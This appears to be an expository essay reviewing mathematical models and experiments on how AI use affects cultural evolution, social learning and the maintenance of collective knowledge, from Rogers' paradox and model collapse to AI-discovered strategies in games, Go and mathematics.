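
Zhong and colleagues say they chose starting values that made the system sensitive to AI, and settings for the group experiment in which complements were better for the group. Their simulations therefore show that the dilemma can arise, but not how often. The settings also differ between experiments. In the 100-run comparison of groups, the complement reduces error by 20 per cent and spread by 50 per cent, and the substitute reduces them by 30 and 75 per cent. With those figures, even a complement can do harm, since 1,000 bean growers would lose 1.9 kilos per generation with the complement and 3.0 with the substitute, instead of gaining 0.49 without AI.

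Experiments on AI and creativity don't supply the missing numbers either. They measure how similar people's work is, but growth in Henrich's model depends on the best results. If AI improves the worst copies and leaves the best ones unchanged, the spread shrinks but growth doesn't slow. Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which GPT-4 helped the weakest writers most, suggests that this sometimes happens. We therefore can't tell from the spread alone whether bad results or good ones were lost.

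Bell estimated α and β for weavers in Tonga, and a better test would estimate them for people learning the same craft with and without AI. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cite Henrich's model much more often than they validate it, and that evidence about AI's effect on social learning is still indirect.

Another assumption, that learners' results are still independent, probably makes AI look too good, because people who rely on the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes and discoveries. If 1,000 substitute users produced only as much variety as 600 independent learners, their skill would fall instead of growing.

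Zhong and colleagues note that people with AI may get through rounds of learning faster, which could work in the other direction, but the model leaves this out. In the bean example, substitute users would match people without AI if they completed two rounds in the time that others took for one. They would need more than six rounds in that time to match complement users. The model also treats the effects of AI as fixed, whereas real systems change. Developers may respond to narrow answers by making their AI models more varied, and a society could adopt a better AI model long before 18 generations have passed.

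### An algorithm that finds the best ideas

AI can also help people find someone worth copying. Zhong and colleagues mention this possibility but don't model it. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024) simulated a perfect recommendation algorithm with a complete record of everyone's inventions and how useful each one was.

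The model had 100 people, each with 1,000 units of effort. Inventing something took 10 units, copying a neighbour took 5 and copying through the algorithm took 1. Inventions built on one another in levels, so a person needed something at level 3 before acquiring anything at level 4. About half of attempted inventions were useless and a few were very valuable. At each step, a person consulted the algorithm with probability r and otherwise looked to their most successful neighbour. People tried to invent only when they had found nothing new to copy.

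As people used the algorithm more, they reached higher levels but produced fewer different inventions. The usefulness of what they had acquired rose at first and then fell. It was highest when people had only one neighbour on average and consulted the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time. People with many neighbours gained less because good ideas already reached them quickly. Learning from both neighbours and the algorithm worked better than learning from either alone at every combination of costs and network density tested.

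The fall at high values of r happens because an algorithm that always has something to offer leaves people with no reason to invent, so it soon has fewer good inventions to recommend. Making people worse at copying one another could even help. Without the algorithm, people who copied a random neighbour did considerably worse than those who copied the most successful one. When people relied heavily on the algorithm, random copying gave better results, because it often failed and people then had to invent something, which the algorithm spread.

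The best mixture produced fewer different inventions than a population without the algorithm, which is a counterexample to the idea that any loss of diversity is harmful. But the algorithm is unrealistically good at judging usefulness. It also never invents anything, which Czaplicka and colleagues name as a limitation. The result also depends on the rule that people invent only as a last resort. If some people enjoyed experimenting, heavy use of the algorithm would do less damage.

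### One adviser for everyone

In the models so far, people copy whole skills or inventions. People also adjust their opinions towards those of the people around them, and a widely used AI system can change whose opinion counts. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a standard model of belief averaging. Suppose each gardener estimates the best sowing date from one imprecise observation and gets no further evidence. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, and eventually they all agree.

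The best estimate is the plain average of the original observations. The estimate people agree on usually differs from it because some people have more listeners than others. Acemoglu and colleagues call this difference the learning gap.

They then add an AI system that learns from people's current estimates and gives everyone the same answer. If its current answer is a, its next answer is

a′ = ρa + (1 − ρ)m

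Here m is the average of people's estimates, weighted by how much each group contributes to the training data. The system changes its answer slowly when ρ is close to 1 and follows current opinion closely when ρ is close to 0. People mix the system's answer with their neighbours' estimates, and some rely on the system's answer more than others do.

Take 200 gardeners in a valley and 100 on a hill, and suppose that two people from the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The valley made two-thirds of the observations, so it should have 66.7 per cent of the influence on the final estimate. Without AI it has 75.9 per cent, because valley gardeners mostly hear from each other while hill gardeners hear a good deal from the valley. Now add an AI system whose training data represent each group in proportion to its size. The formula that Acemoglu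 and colleagues derive gives the valley this much influence:

| Weight that people give the AI's answer | Slow updating (ρ = 0.9) | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in both groups | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% in the valley, 90% on the hill | 71.2% | 78.4% |

The AI system brings the valley's influence closer to 66.7 per cent in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where the AI updates quickly and only the hill gardeners rely on it, it moves that influence further away. The hill gardeners replace their own group's evidence with an answer that follows current opinion, which the valley already dominates. The valley gardeners take little notice of the AI and hear little from the hill.

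A developer can't know exactly who will rely on a system or how separate the groups are. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights would reduce the learning gap across a whole range of circumstances. They prove that, for two sufficiently separate groups, a range of weights does so if the system updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none does if it updates faster.

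The test is strict because a system fails if it makes things worse in even one of the circumstances considered. A fast system could still help in most of them, as it does when all gardeners rely on it equally. The model also favors slow updating unfairly because all the evidence arrives at the start, so a system that keeps its early answers preserves the best information anyone will ever have. If the best sowing date shifted with the climate, a slow system would keep recommending the old one.

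Correcting the training data is difficult. In this example, giving the valley more than 80 per cent of the training weight always increases the learning gap, and the increase is larger when the groups mix less. Giving the smaller group more than half the weight can help, but when people rely on the system only a little, this helps only at intermediate levels of separation. It overcorrects if the groups mix freely, and it amplifies the smaller group's opinions too much if they hardly mix.

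### Local advisers

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global system with several local ones. Suppose the valley gardeners know about floods and the hill gardeners know about frost. Each local system learns about one subject from the group with first-hand knowledge of it, and that group relies on the system more than the other group does. They prove that these local systems reduce the learning gap on both subjects compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

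The global system does worse because it uses the same training weights for every subject, not because of its size. Giving valley sources more weight improves its answers about floods but harms its answers about frost. A chatbot that learned to rely on valley sources for floods and hill sources for frost could avoid much of this problem. Real models probably do this to some extent, because text often reveals who is writing and what they know.

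The comparison also favours local systems by assuming that each one learns from the right people. A local system trained on a group that was confidently wrong would have no such advantage. Everyone still ends up with the same belief about each subject, whether the systems are local or global. The result is about accuracy, so it doesn't show that local systems preserve a variety of opinions.

### Several models that learn from each other

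Separate systems stay separate only if they don't train on each other's output. In the main experiment in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, where models did train on their pooled output, each group shared 0.8 million tokens, so a model in a group of sixteen received only 50,000. The best number of models depended on how long the process continued and how large the models were:

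| Test | Number of models with the lowest average error |
|---|---|
| First two rounds (GPT-2) or three rounds (OPT-125m) | 1 |
| All ten rounds, smaller models | 4 |
| All ten rounds, models almost three times as large | 16 |

Over 20 rounds, the best number of OPT-125m models kept rising. Replacing 10 per cent of the synthetic text with original text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed how many models worked best.

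Part of the benefit may come from giving each model less bad text to learn from. The paper also suggests that a model may learn something from another model's text even when the model that wrote it would not. Some smaller tests support this, suggesting that it helps to have models that differ. Adding a second model trained on the same text did not prevent the decline, while pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model worked better than pairing two of the same kind. Two models that specialised in different collections of text, each tested on its own collection, beat a single model trained on both from the first round.

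Exchanging text can also wear those differences away. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, gave three small models different specialities, two in science questions and one in school mathematics. They then retrained the models for 15 generations, in some conditions on a mixture of original text and the three models' pooled output. The models got better at each other's specialities, and their scores on each task converged. In a typical case, a model's error on another's speciality fell from about 3 to about 2, the same as the specialist's. Each model gained knowledge. Models with equal scores can still give different answers, but a specialist has less left to contribute once the others have caught up.

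Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, show how the pattern of exchange between models affects how different they remain. If each model learns equally from its own real data and from synthetic text drawn evenly from all the models, half of what it learns is the same for every model. The gap between any two models therefore settles at half the gap between their real data. Wei and colleagues measure diversity by variance, which squares these gaps, so a quarter of the original diversity remains.

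More generally, if the models exchange text symmetrically and reproduce their training data accurately, the share of diversity that remains is at most

1/(1 + λμ)²

where λ is the amount of synthetic data relative to real data, and μ measures how well connected the network is. In the example, both are 1. Now divide the models into two equal communities that take 95 per cent of their synthetic text from their own members and 5 per cent from the other community. This reduces μ to 0.1, and the differences between the communities keep 83 per cent of their original variance. Models within each community still become much more alike. A few weak links therefore let some knowledge pass between communities without erasing what distinguishes them, much like the occasional visits between subgroups in the simulations of human inventors by Derex and colleagues.

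Wei and colleagues tested these predictions with four image models, three of which had real pictures of only some kinds of object, such as cats and deer. The models generally became alike faster when they exchanged more images or had denser connections. Models that trained only on their own output stayed different partly because they were breaking down in different ways, so a high diversity score can result from such failures.

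## Who keeps finding things out

A lineage of models can stay accurate if it keeps receiving new text about the world, but people have to make the discoveries that the text reports. A gardener who tests different sowing weeks loses time and part of a crop, while anyone who later asks a chatbot gets the result with almost no effort. If nearly everyone asks instead of experimenting, the chatbot will run short of new results to pass on.

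Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem. In all of them, easy access to answers weakens the incentive to find things out. The amount of harm predicted depends on each model's assumptions about people and AI.

### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined an animal called the snerdwump that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps learn individually, and others copy a random member of the previous generation. Rogers showed that copying doesn't make the species better off, even though it takes less effort than learning individually.

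The bean growers can illustrate why. Suppose that knowing the right week to sow is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3, so a gardener who finds out always ends up with 0.70. Copying is free, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the right week changes between one generation and the next. If everyone else finds out, someone who copies is right 95 per cent of the time and ends up with 0.95. Copying therefore spreads. As it does, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older:

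| Gardeners who find out | Copiers who are right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 95% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 83% | 0.79 |
| 12.3% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.50 |

People stop switching when copying pays no more than finding out. If finding out costs c and the right answer changes with probability u, the share of people who still find out at that point is

u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

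With c = 0.3 and u = 0.05, this is 12.3 per cent. Everyone's payoff is then 0.70, the same as before anyone copied. The average payoff would be highest, at 0.81, if about 38 per cent of gardeners found things out for themselves. But each of those gardeners could then raise their own payoff to 0.88 by copying.

These are long-run averages. In simulations in the textbook chapter *Rogers' Paradox*, populations with copiers sometimes did better than populations of only individual learners. They sometimes did much worse, because the environment changed and everything they had copied became wrong at once.

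*The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes copiers as "information scroungers". That seems too harsh for human culture, and Rogers concluded that if culture does make people better off, the reason must be something his model leaves out. For example, an answer in his model is either right or wrong, so snerdwumps can't improve on what they copy, whereas the best learners in Henrich's model do. Snerdwumps also never check what they copy.

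### An AI system that learns from everyone

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI system to the model in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. In their simulations, 1,000 people live in a world where the best behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. People who try to work out the best behaviour themselves succeed about 63 per cent of the time, after allowing for a penalty for trying. They can instead ask the AI without a penalty, and it is right as often as the average person was in the previous step. People who behave in the best way are more likely to survive, and newcomers adopt the survivors' ways of learning.

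In the long run, about 58 per cent of people had the right behaviour, with or without the AI. Making it harder to learn from other people, which gave the AI an advantage, did not change this figure. The AI could spread what people knew but added no new knowledge.

Collins and colleagues tried several remedies. When they blocked the AI wherever its answers were likely to be worse than people's own, people relied on it much less, but the population knew no more than before. Letting people override a wrong answer and find out for themselves did help. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time and finding out for oneself works 63 per cent of the time, someone who asks the AI first and finds out for themselves when it is wrong will be right about 84 per cent of the time. The gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly, and it depends on people recognising wrong answers without effort,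 which is often the hard part.

Retraining the AI less often did little harm up to a point, but long gaps left it with outdated answers. An AI that found things out for itself raised the population's knowledge considerably if doing so took few resources and the AI was usually right. If it was often wrong and people didn't check its answers, the population ended up knowing less.

Relying on AI may also make people worse at finding things out. In one simulation, each use of the AI reduced a person's own success rate by 10 per cent, so after ten uses it was about a third of its original level. This lowered the population's knowledge even though people could override wrong answers. When people could also learn from one another, which took more effort, they gradually gave up the AI and kept their knowledge high. This presumably works only if enough capable people remain.

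### How accurate the AI can stay

Le includes the AI's training text in the calculation. People either find out a fact themselves and write the truth, or ask the current model and repeat its answer. What they write becomes training data for the next model. Everyone moves towards whichever option benefits them more.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes effort worth c, for a net benefit of 1 − c. Asking a model takes almost no effort, so the expected benefit is about equal to the model's accuracy. If accuracy rose above 1 − c, more people would ask, fewer would write anything new, and the next model would be worse, whereas lower accuracy would lead more people to find things out and make the next model better. Accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, which is 70 per cent when c is 0.3.

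This result changes if finding things out becomes easier, but not with a better design or more data. If c fell to 0.1, the model would settle at 90 per cent accuracy, because people would abandon a less accurate one.

With u = 0.05, 12.3 per cent of the training text must come from people who found out, the same figure as in Rogers' model. Asking a model that learned from everyone has the same effect as copying a random person. Several complications raise the amount of fresh text or the number of people who must supply it:

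- If the model writes 30 per cent of the training text directly, 17.5 per cent of people must find out. If it writes 60 per cent, 31 per cent must.
- If 10 per cent of facts get lost each time a model copies them, 29 per cent of the text must be fresh. Even if facts never changed, 19 per cent would have to be.
- If the model always repeats the most common claim, 32 per cent of the text must be fresh, because a new fact has to outnumber the old one before the model adopts it.

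Le also assumes that people who ask write as much as people who find out. If those who ask wrote only a fifth as much, fewer than 3 per cent of people could supply the 12.3 per cent of text that is fresh. A small group of specialists might therefore be enough to sustain the model. But everyone would still end up with 0.70, because the model would be no more accurate.

In Le's simulation, people did better at first, while most of them were still finding things out, and then slowly fell back to where they had started. A study that measured the benefits of AI soon after people adopted it could therefore find real gains that don't last.

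Cheap checking changes the outcome. Suppose that people can ask the model, check the answer for 0.05, and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. The population then settles on a mixture of people who check and people who simply ask, with a model accuracy of

1 − 0.05 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.93

Both groups end up with 0.93 instead of 0.70. A checker loses 0.05 every time but the full 0.3 only 7 per cent of the time. If checking reduced the payoff by more than 0.21, it would no longer be worthwhile and the paradox would return.

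However, this outcome requires about 68 per cent of people to check the model's answers, even if the model wrote none of the training text directly. If it wrote 30 per cent, nearly everyone would have to check. The checks must also be reliable and take much less effort than finding the answer independently. Looking up a quotation can meet both conditions, but the only good way to check a sowing date may be to grow the beans.

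The paradox also weakens if some people find things out more easily than others. Le spread the cost of finding out evenly between 0 and 0.6, still averaging 0.3. When the model wrote 30 per cent of the text, its accuracy settled at 81 per cent. People with costs below 0.19 kept finding things out for themselves and were no better or worse off. Everyone else gained by asking the model, and the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84. For someone with a cost of 0.6, the payoff rose from 0.40 to 0.81. Unequal costs seem closer to real life than equal ones, because a plant scientist can investigate a bean disease much more easily than most gardeners can.

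Le has not tested any of these results on real users. They follow from the assumptions, and the simulations confirm only that the algebra is right.

### When AI use leaves everyone worse off

In Le's model, people can lose their gains from AI but don't end up worse off than before. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion by considering people who work together. In their model, two people make something that benefits them both, and each can do their half themselves, use AI or do nothing.

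Suppose each half done by a person is worth 2.25 to each partner. If both work, each receives a total benefit, b, of 4.5. The effort of working takes away 2, so each ends up with 2.5. A person who did nothing would avoid losing that 2 but would give up 2.25 in benefit, so without AI everyone works.

Using AI subtracts only 1.5 from the user's payoff, and at first its work is just as good. But as more people use it, later models train on more AI output and get worse. When both partners use AI, their joint benefit falls from b to b − mx, where x is the share of people who use AI. With m = 2, half of the work is worth 2.25 − x to each partner when AI does it.

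People switch to AI as long as doing so raises their own payoff. When half of them use it, an AI half is worth 1.75, so each AI user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in benefit. AI users have no reason to switch back, but their partners also lose 0.5 each. Half of people have a partner who uses AI, so the average payoff falls by 0.25, from 2.5 to 2.25.

Baumann and colleagues prove that something similar always happens when people would do a task without AI and its arrival leads to a stable mixture of human and AI work. This holds however quality falls, as long as it keeps falling as more people use AI. In this example, a little AI use would have been good for everyone. The average payoff would peak at about 2.53 if 12.5 per cent of people used AI, but nothing stops others from using it too.

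The theorem doesn't apply to every task. With the same costs for human work and AI, the model gives these average payoffs for four kinds of task:

| Task | Example | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wouldn't bother; AI quality falls slightly | Transcribing meetings | 0 | 1.60 |
| People wouldn't bother; AI quality falls sharply | Documenting computer code | 0 | 0.38 |
| People would do it anyway; AI quality falls slightly | Support for medical diagnosis | 2.50 | 2.60 |
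| People would do it anyway; AI quality falls sharply | Poetry, journalism, scientific research | 2.50 | 2.25 |

The first two tasks have a benefit of 3.5 instead of 4.5, which is too low to make human work worthwhile. A slight fall means m = 0.4. AI always helps with these neglected tasks, because some work is better than none. For a task like diagnosis, where everyone switches to AI, AI helps only if the effort saved outweighs the loss of quality.

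Harm can spread through habit when people use the same approach for neglected tasks and for work like poetry, a case Baumann and colleagues also consider. In their example, the loss from AI grows from 0.12 to 0.75 as neglected tasks increase from none to 56 per cent of people's time, because these tasks lead more people to use AI for everything. Above 62.5 per cent, AI becomes beneficial again, because without it people would give up on both kinds of work.

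The argument depends on AI getting worse with use, and nobody has measured m for poetry or research. The continued improvement of frontier models doesn't prove that m is zero. But if technical progress outweighs the damage, AI may never become poor enough for people to go back to doing the work themselves. The theorem then wouldn't apply, because everyone would use AI.

### General knowledge as a by-product

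Peterson described another route to harm in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). Simulated people choose between traditional methods and a cheaper AI process that stays close to the centre of what is known. In the default simulation, making AI content 20 per cent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. Unlike a model that trains on whatever it is given, these people can seek out unusual knowledge when they think it worthwhile, so how much a society loses depends on whether people notice what AI leaves out.

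In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) focus on why people contribute to shared knowledge. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how bean diseases spread, from context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with the plants in one garden. A gardener who investigates sick plants mainly wants to save the crop, but also learns something about the disease that can help others. General knowledge is thus a by-product of work people do for their own reasons.

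General knowledge encourages people to investigate problems themselves, but a ready answer to a specific problem discourages it. The more people know about bean diseases in general, the more a gardener can learn from examining a sick plant. If an AI system diagnoses the plant instead, the gardener has less reason to examine it. The crop may do better that year, but other gardeners learn less.

Let K be the stock of general knowledge, measured as precision (one divided by the variance of people's errors). A generation's efforts add precision E, and then the world changes by an amount with variance v. The next generation starts with K′, where

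1/K′ = 1/(K + E) + v

If K is 4, E is 1 and v is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.25, so K stays at 4. If people stopped making any effort, K would fall to 3.3 after one generation, 2 after five and 1.3 after ten.

Whether a society can recover from a low K depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage change in effort when its reward changes by 1 per cent. When K is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to K². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of K, so the effort people make is proportional to K^(ε/2).

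If K halves, maintaining it takes a quarter as much effort. If ε is 2, people make half as much effort as before, which is more than enough for K to recover. If ε is 6, they make only an eighth as much, so K keeps falling towards zero. The dividing line is ε = 4, where a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

When ε is above 4, a society with enough general knowledge can still maintain it if AI advice is not too accurate. As the advice becomes more accurate, the society needs more general knowledge to avoid collapse. Above some level of accuracy, people make too little effort to sustain any general knowledge, and K falls to zero from any starting level.

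When ε is below 4, there is no such trap, but more accurate advice still reduces K. In both cases, welfare eventually falls as accuracy rises. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, so if K disappeared, even perfect advice about a particular garden would be worthless.

One proposal is to limit the accuracy of AI advice by deliberately adding noise. If general knowledge is already low, a regulator would first suppress the advice completely until that knowledge recovered, then allow it up to a permanent limit on accuracy. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot". The limit need not be very strict. In large, well-connected societies, it approaches ε/(1 + ε) of the accuracy that would cause collapse, or 83 per cent if ε is 5.

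This proposal concerns personalised advice, not general knowledge, such as how diseases spread. Better sharing of general knowledge always helps in the model, even if AI does the sharing. Real chatbots both give personalised advice and share general knowledge, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that the harm from the advice can still outweigh the benefit of the sharing unless sharing improves fast enough as the advice gets more accurate.

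The claim that more sharing always helps conflicts with the results of Derex and Boyd's remedy game, where fully connected groups did worse. The results differ because K in the economists' model is a single quantity, so everyone's discoveries add to the same stock and there are no separate lines of work to lose. A society that followed the economists' advice might therefore know more about its current methods but have fewer alternatives to combine.

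### The assumptions side by side

| Model | What people choose | What happens to the AI | What the worst result requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Find out, copy a person or ask AI | It knows what the average person knows | Nobody overrides wrong answers |
| Le | Find out, ask, or ask and check | It gets less accurate as fewer people find out | Equal costs and expensive checks |
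| Baumann and colleagues | Work, use AI or do nothing | It gets worse as more people use it | A task people would do anyway and a large enough fall in quality |
| Peterson | Traditional methods or cheaper AI | It leaves out unusual knowledge | People don't notice the value of what is missing |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | How much effort to make | Its advice stays equally accurate | Very elastic effort and no general knowledge from AI |

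Baumann and colleagues argue that a stable mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm. But Le's version with unequal costs also produces a stable mixture, of people who find things out and people who ask, and in it the average person gains. Researchers therefore couldn't tell which model was right just by seeing that some journalists use AI and others don't. They would need to know why the others had kept working without it.

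### Effort and its measurement

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, agree with Acemoglu and colleagues that people have too little incentive to contribute to general knowledge, but they doubt that this leads to collapse. Their main objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Licensing, liability and reputation force doctors and engineers to keep learning. People without such pressures might cut back much more, so a single elasticity for a whole society could be misleading.

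They suggest comparing organisations that adopt AI at different times and measuring how much their members contribute to shared repositories and documentation. They acknowledge that people might still be sharing ideas where researchers can't see it. This also makes the decline in activity on public knowledge sites harder to interpret.

Even a perfect study of this kind would not settle the matter, because Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 refers to how strongly effort responds to its reward. A researcher would also have to estimate how much a given improvement in AI reduces that reward.

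They also propose testing whether AI advice eventually gets worse as general knowledge declines. This would be a good test of their own simplified version of the theory, in which the AI depends on the shared stock of knowledge. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main model, the advice stays accurate but people lose the ability to benefit from it, so continued improvement in AI would not refute that model.

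The proposed limit on accuracy has practical problems too. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its product worse and that countries would struggle to agree on a common limit. They prefer better ways of sharing human knowledge. They note that people have raised similar alarms before; Socrates, for example, warned that writing would weaken memory. Such precedents are a reason to be cautious about the current alarm, but AI differs from writing because it can do people's reasoning as well as store their conclusions.

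### Other sources of general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi object that Acemoglu and colleagues assume AI can't produce general knowledge, even though AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures have added to what biologists know. AI could also help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a programmer's one-off fix into documentation others can use.

The objection applies to the main model, but Acemoglu and colleagues also analyse a version in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. K then never falls to zero. In the earlier example, people added 1 unit of precision per generation, which kept K at 4. If people stopped completely and AI added only 0.25 units, K would settle at about 2.1. A quarter of the original contribution would preserve about half the stock, because a smaller stock needs much smaller additions to maintain it.

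In that version, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, because it discourages people and doesn't increase what the AI discovers. That last assumption is questionable, since an AI system that gets better at diagnosing plants may well get better at studying plant diseases too. Its discoveries could then make up for some or all of the lost human effort.

Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model leaves out another source of general knowledge. Everyone in the model lives for one period and learns only for immediate benefit. Real societies have overlapping generations, including experienced people whose main contribution is to look after knowledge and teach it. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, citing anthropological research that about a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still productive. Better AI advice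 gives such people little reason to stop this work, since they aren't doing it to solve their own problems.

Mathematically, their contribution works like the fixed contribution from AI, so a fairly small number of dedicated experts could preserve much knowledge. But today's experts learned by doing work that beginners may now hand over to AI. If young gardeners never learn to diagnose a sick plant, there will be fewer experienced gardeners a few decades later. Robbins proposes creating jobs in which senior practitioners check and correct what AI systems produce. Those jobs would preserve knowledge for longer than one career only if the people in them also trained their successors.

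## When AI systems add new knowledge

Most models in which AI use reduces a society's knowledge assume that only people make discoveries. AI systems now make some too. If they find things people would have missed, and people learn them and pass them on, AI adds to the variation that cultural evolution acts on.

### A strategy that people missed

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people would keep an AI-discovered strategy after the AI was removed. Their 1,155 participants played a game on networks of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. Players made ten moves, each along a link worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and could see only the links leading out of their current node.

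A cautious player could find links worth 200 near the start and earn up to 2,000 points. To reach the links worth 400, a player had to take three losses of 50, but could then collect 400 points seven times, for a total of 2,650.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen were entirely human. In the other 15, three machine players joined five people in the first generation, and all later generations were human. The machines learned by trial and error. They practised on 1,000 networks in about five minutes and found the best strategy, while people in the first generation had five minutes for six networks.

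From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether the player was a person or a machine. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network themselves. They then played four new networks, and the next generation could learn from how they played.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others then learned it. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the second generation learned it from the machines. Nine of these populations kept it until the last generation.

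People missed the strategy because they avoided losses. They took paths with three losses 260 times, whereas players moving at random would have done so 736 times. People in the first generation increasingly avoided losses over their six practice rounds, so more practice of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

"Kept" is a generous description, though. The researchers counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person in eight was enough. The estimated average scores give a fuller picture:

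| Generation | Mixed populations | Human-only populations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,887 | 1,482 | 405 |
| Fifth | 1,815 | 1,586 | 229 |

The average player in the mixed populations stayed below 2,000 points, so many people evidently did not use the strategy consistently. The gap shrank partly because the mixed populations lost some skill, but more because the human-only populations improved.

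Those who did learn the strategy seem to have understood it. They never played the same network twice, so copying a particular path would not have helped them. In the mixed populations, 39.8 per cent of the people who had learned from others wrote about deliberately accepting losses, compared with 1.9 per cent in the human-only populations.

### Better results from fewer ancestors

In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90 per cent of people chose to learn from a machine. By the last generation, everyone's chain of teachers led back to a machine rather than to a person in the first generation. Each population began with eight possible cultural ancestors, but at most three had descendants by the end, and all three used the same strategy. The mixed populations still performed better than the human-only ones.

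Payoff-biased copying always narrows ancestry like this. In Henrich's model, skill can grow even though everyone copies a single person. Ancestry is also a poor guide to the variety of strategies. Nearly all the human-only populations knew only the cautious strategy, and the mixed populations also learned a second one from the machines.

The narrowing might have done more harm in a different task, because the network game had one best strategy and nothing to combine it with. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, players needed ingredients from two separate paths, so a population that copied only the early leaders could lose something it needed later.

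### Hard to find, easy to pass on, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery has a lasting effect on human culture only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better.

They explored these conditions in a simulation. Suppose a player makes K attempts, devotes a share q of them to an unusual kind of strategy, and succeeds in each of those with probability d. The chance of discovering the strategy is

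1 − (1 − qd)^K

Simulated people made 10 attempts and devoted 1 per cent of them to the unusual strategy. If one such attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chances are:

| Attempts | 1% on the unusual strategy | 50% on the unusual strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

A machine can therefore succeed where people fail by trying more often, by being less biased, or both. A machine that shared people's bias would need about 50 times as many attempts as an unbiased one.

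In the simulation, discoveries faded when copying often failed or when learners couldn't tell who was doing better. The ability to pick good teachers mattered less if machines stayed in every generation, which is closer to the situation with chatbots. People can then keep using a discovery they couldn't have preserved by themselves, but they depend on the machine for it.

The conditions may be hard to meet. The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a suitable task. In the first version, people couldn't repeat the best strategy even after seeing it, and in the second, only four out of ten managed it with written instructions. When the researchers simplified the task, most people learned the strategy, but some found it without help, which defeated the purpose. In the last pilot, nine out of 20 people copied it without error. The experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's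 discovery, but it doesn't show how many real discoveries are this easy to pass on.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an AI system's influence on people was short-lived. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes this 2022 study, in which people imitated the system's unintuitive but better solutions. The effect faded because later learners did not adopt them. The 2026 task went through long piloting, which made the strategy easier to learn and its advantage easier to see. This probably explains much of the difference between the results.

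Even in the 2026 experiment, six of the 15 mixed populations lost the strategy. Each population had only eight people per generation, so it could lose the strategy if a few people failed to learn it. Larger populations should lose fewer discoveries by chance.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had access to superhuman programs for about a decade. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, many people expected the standard openings to disappear. Youngblood and colleagues report that professionals began to depart from known sequences earlier and more often. Their openings became better and more novel, and the players were not simply copying AlphaGo's moves. They also reconsidered old judgements about which arrangements of stones are strong.

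The study of four centuries of games found that superhuman AI caused only a modest and brief disruption, long after the diversity of openings had begun to fall.

These findings are compatible, because if professionals all adopt the same new opening, their play becomes more novel but not more diverse. The disruption may have been brief because players absorbed the new ideas within a few years and settled on new standard openings, rather than because they forgot what they had learned. In that case, their play would remain better after the openings stopped being novel. Go is good evidence that people can learn something new from AI, but not that their play becomes more varied as a result.

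Brinkmann and colleagues cite similar evidence from chess. In a 2025 study, researchers extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and grandmasters could apply these concepts after seeing only a few examples.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI has added far more to mathematics than to Go. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the most recent was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the help of internal Claude models.

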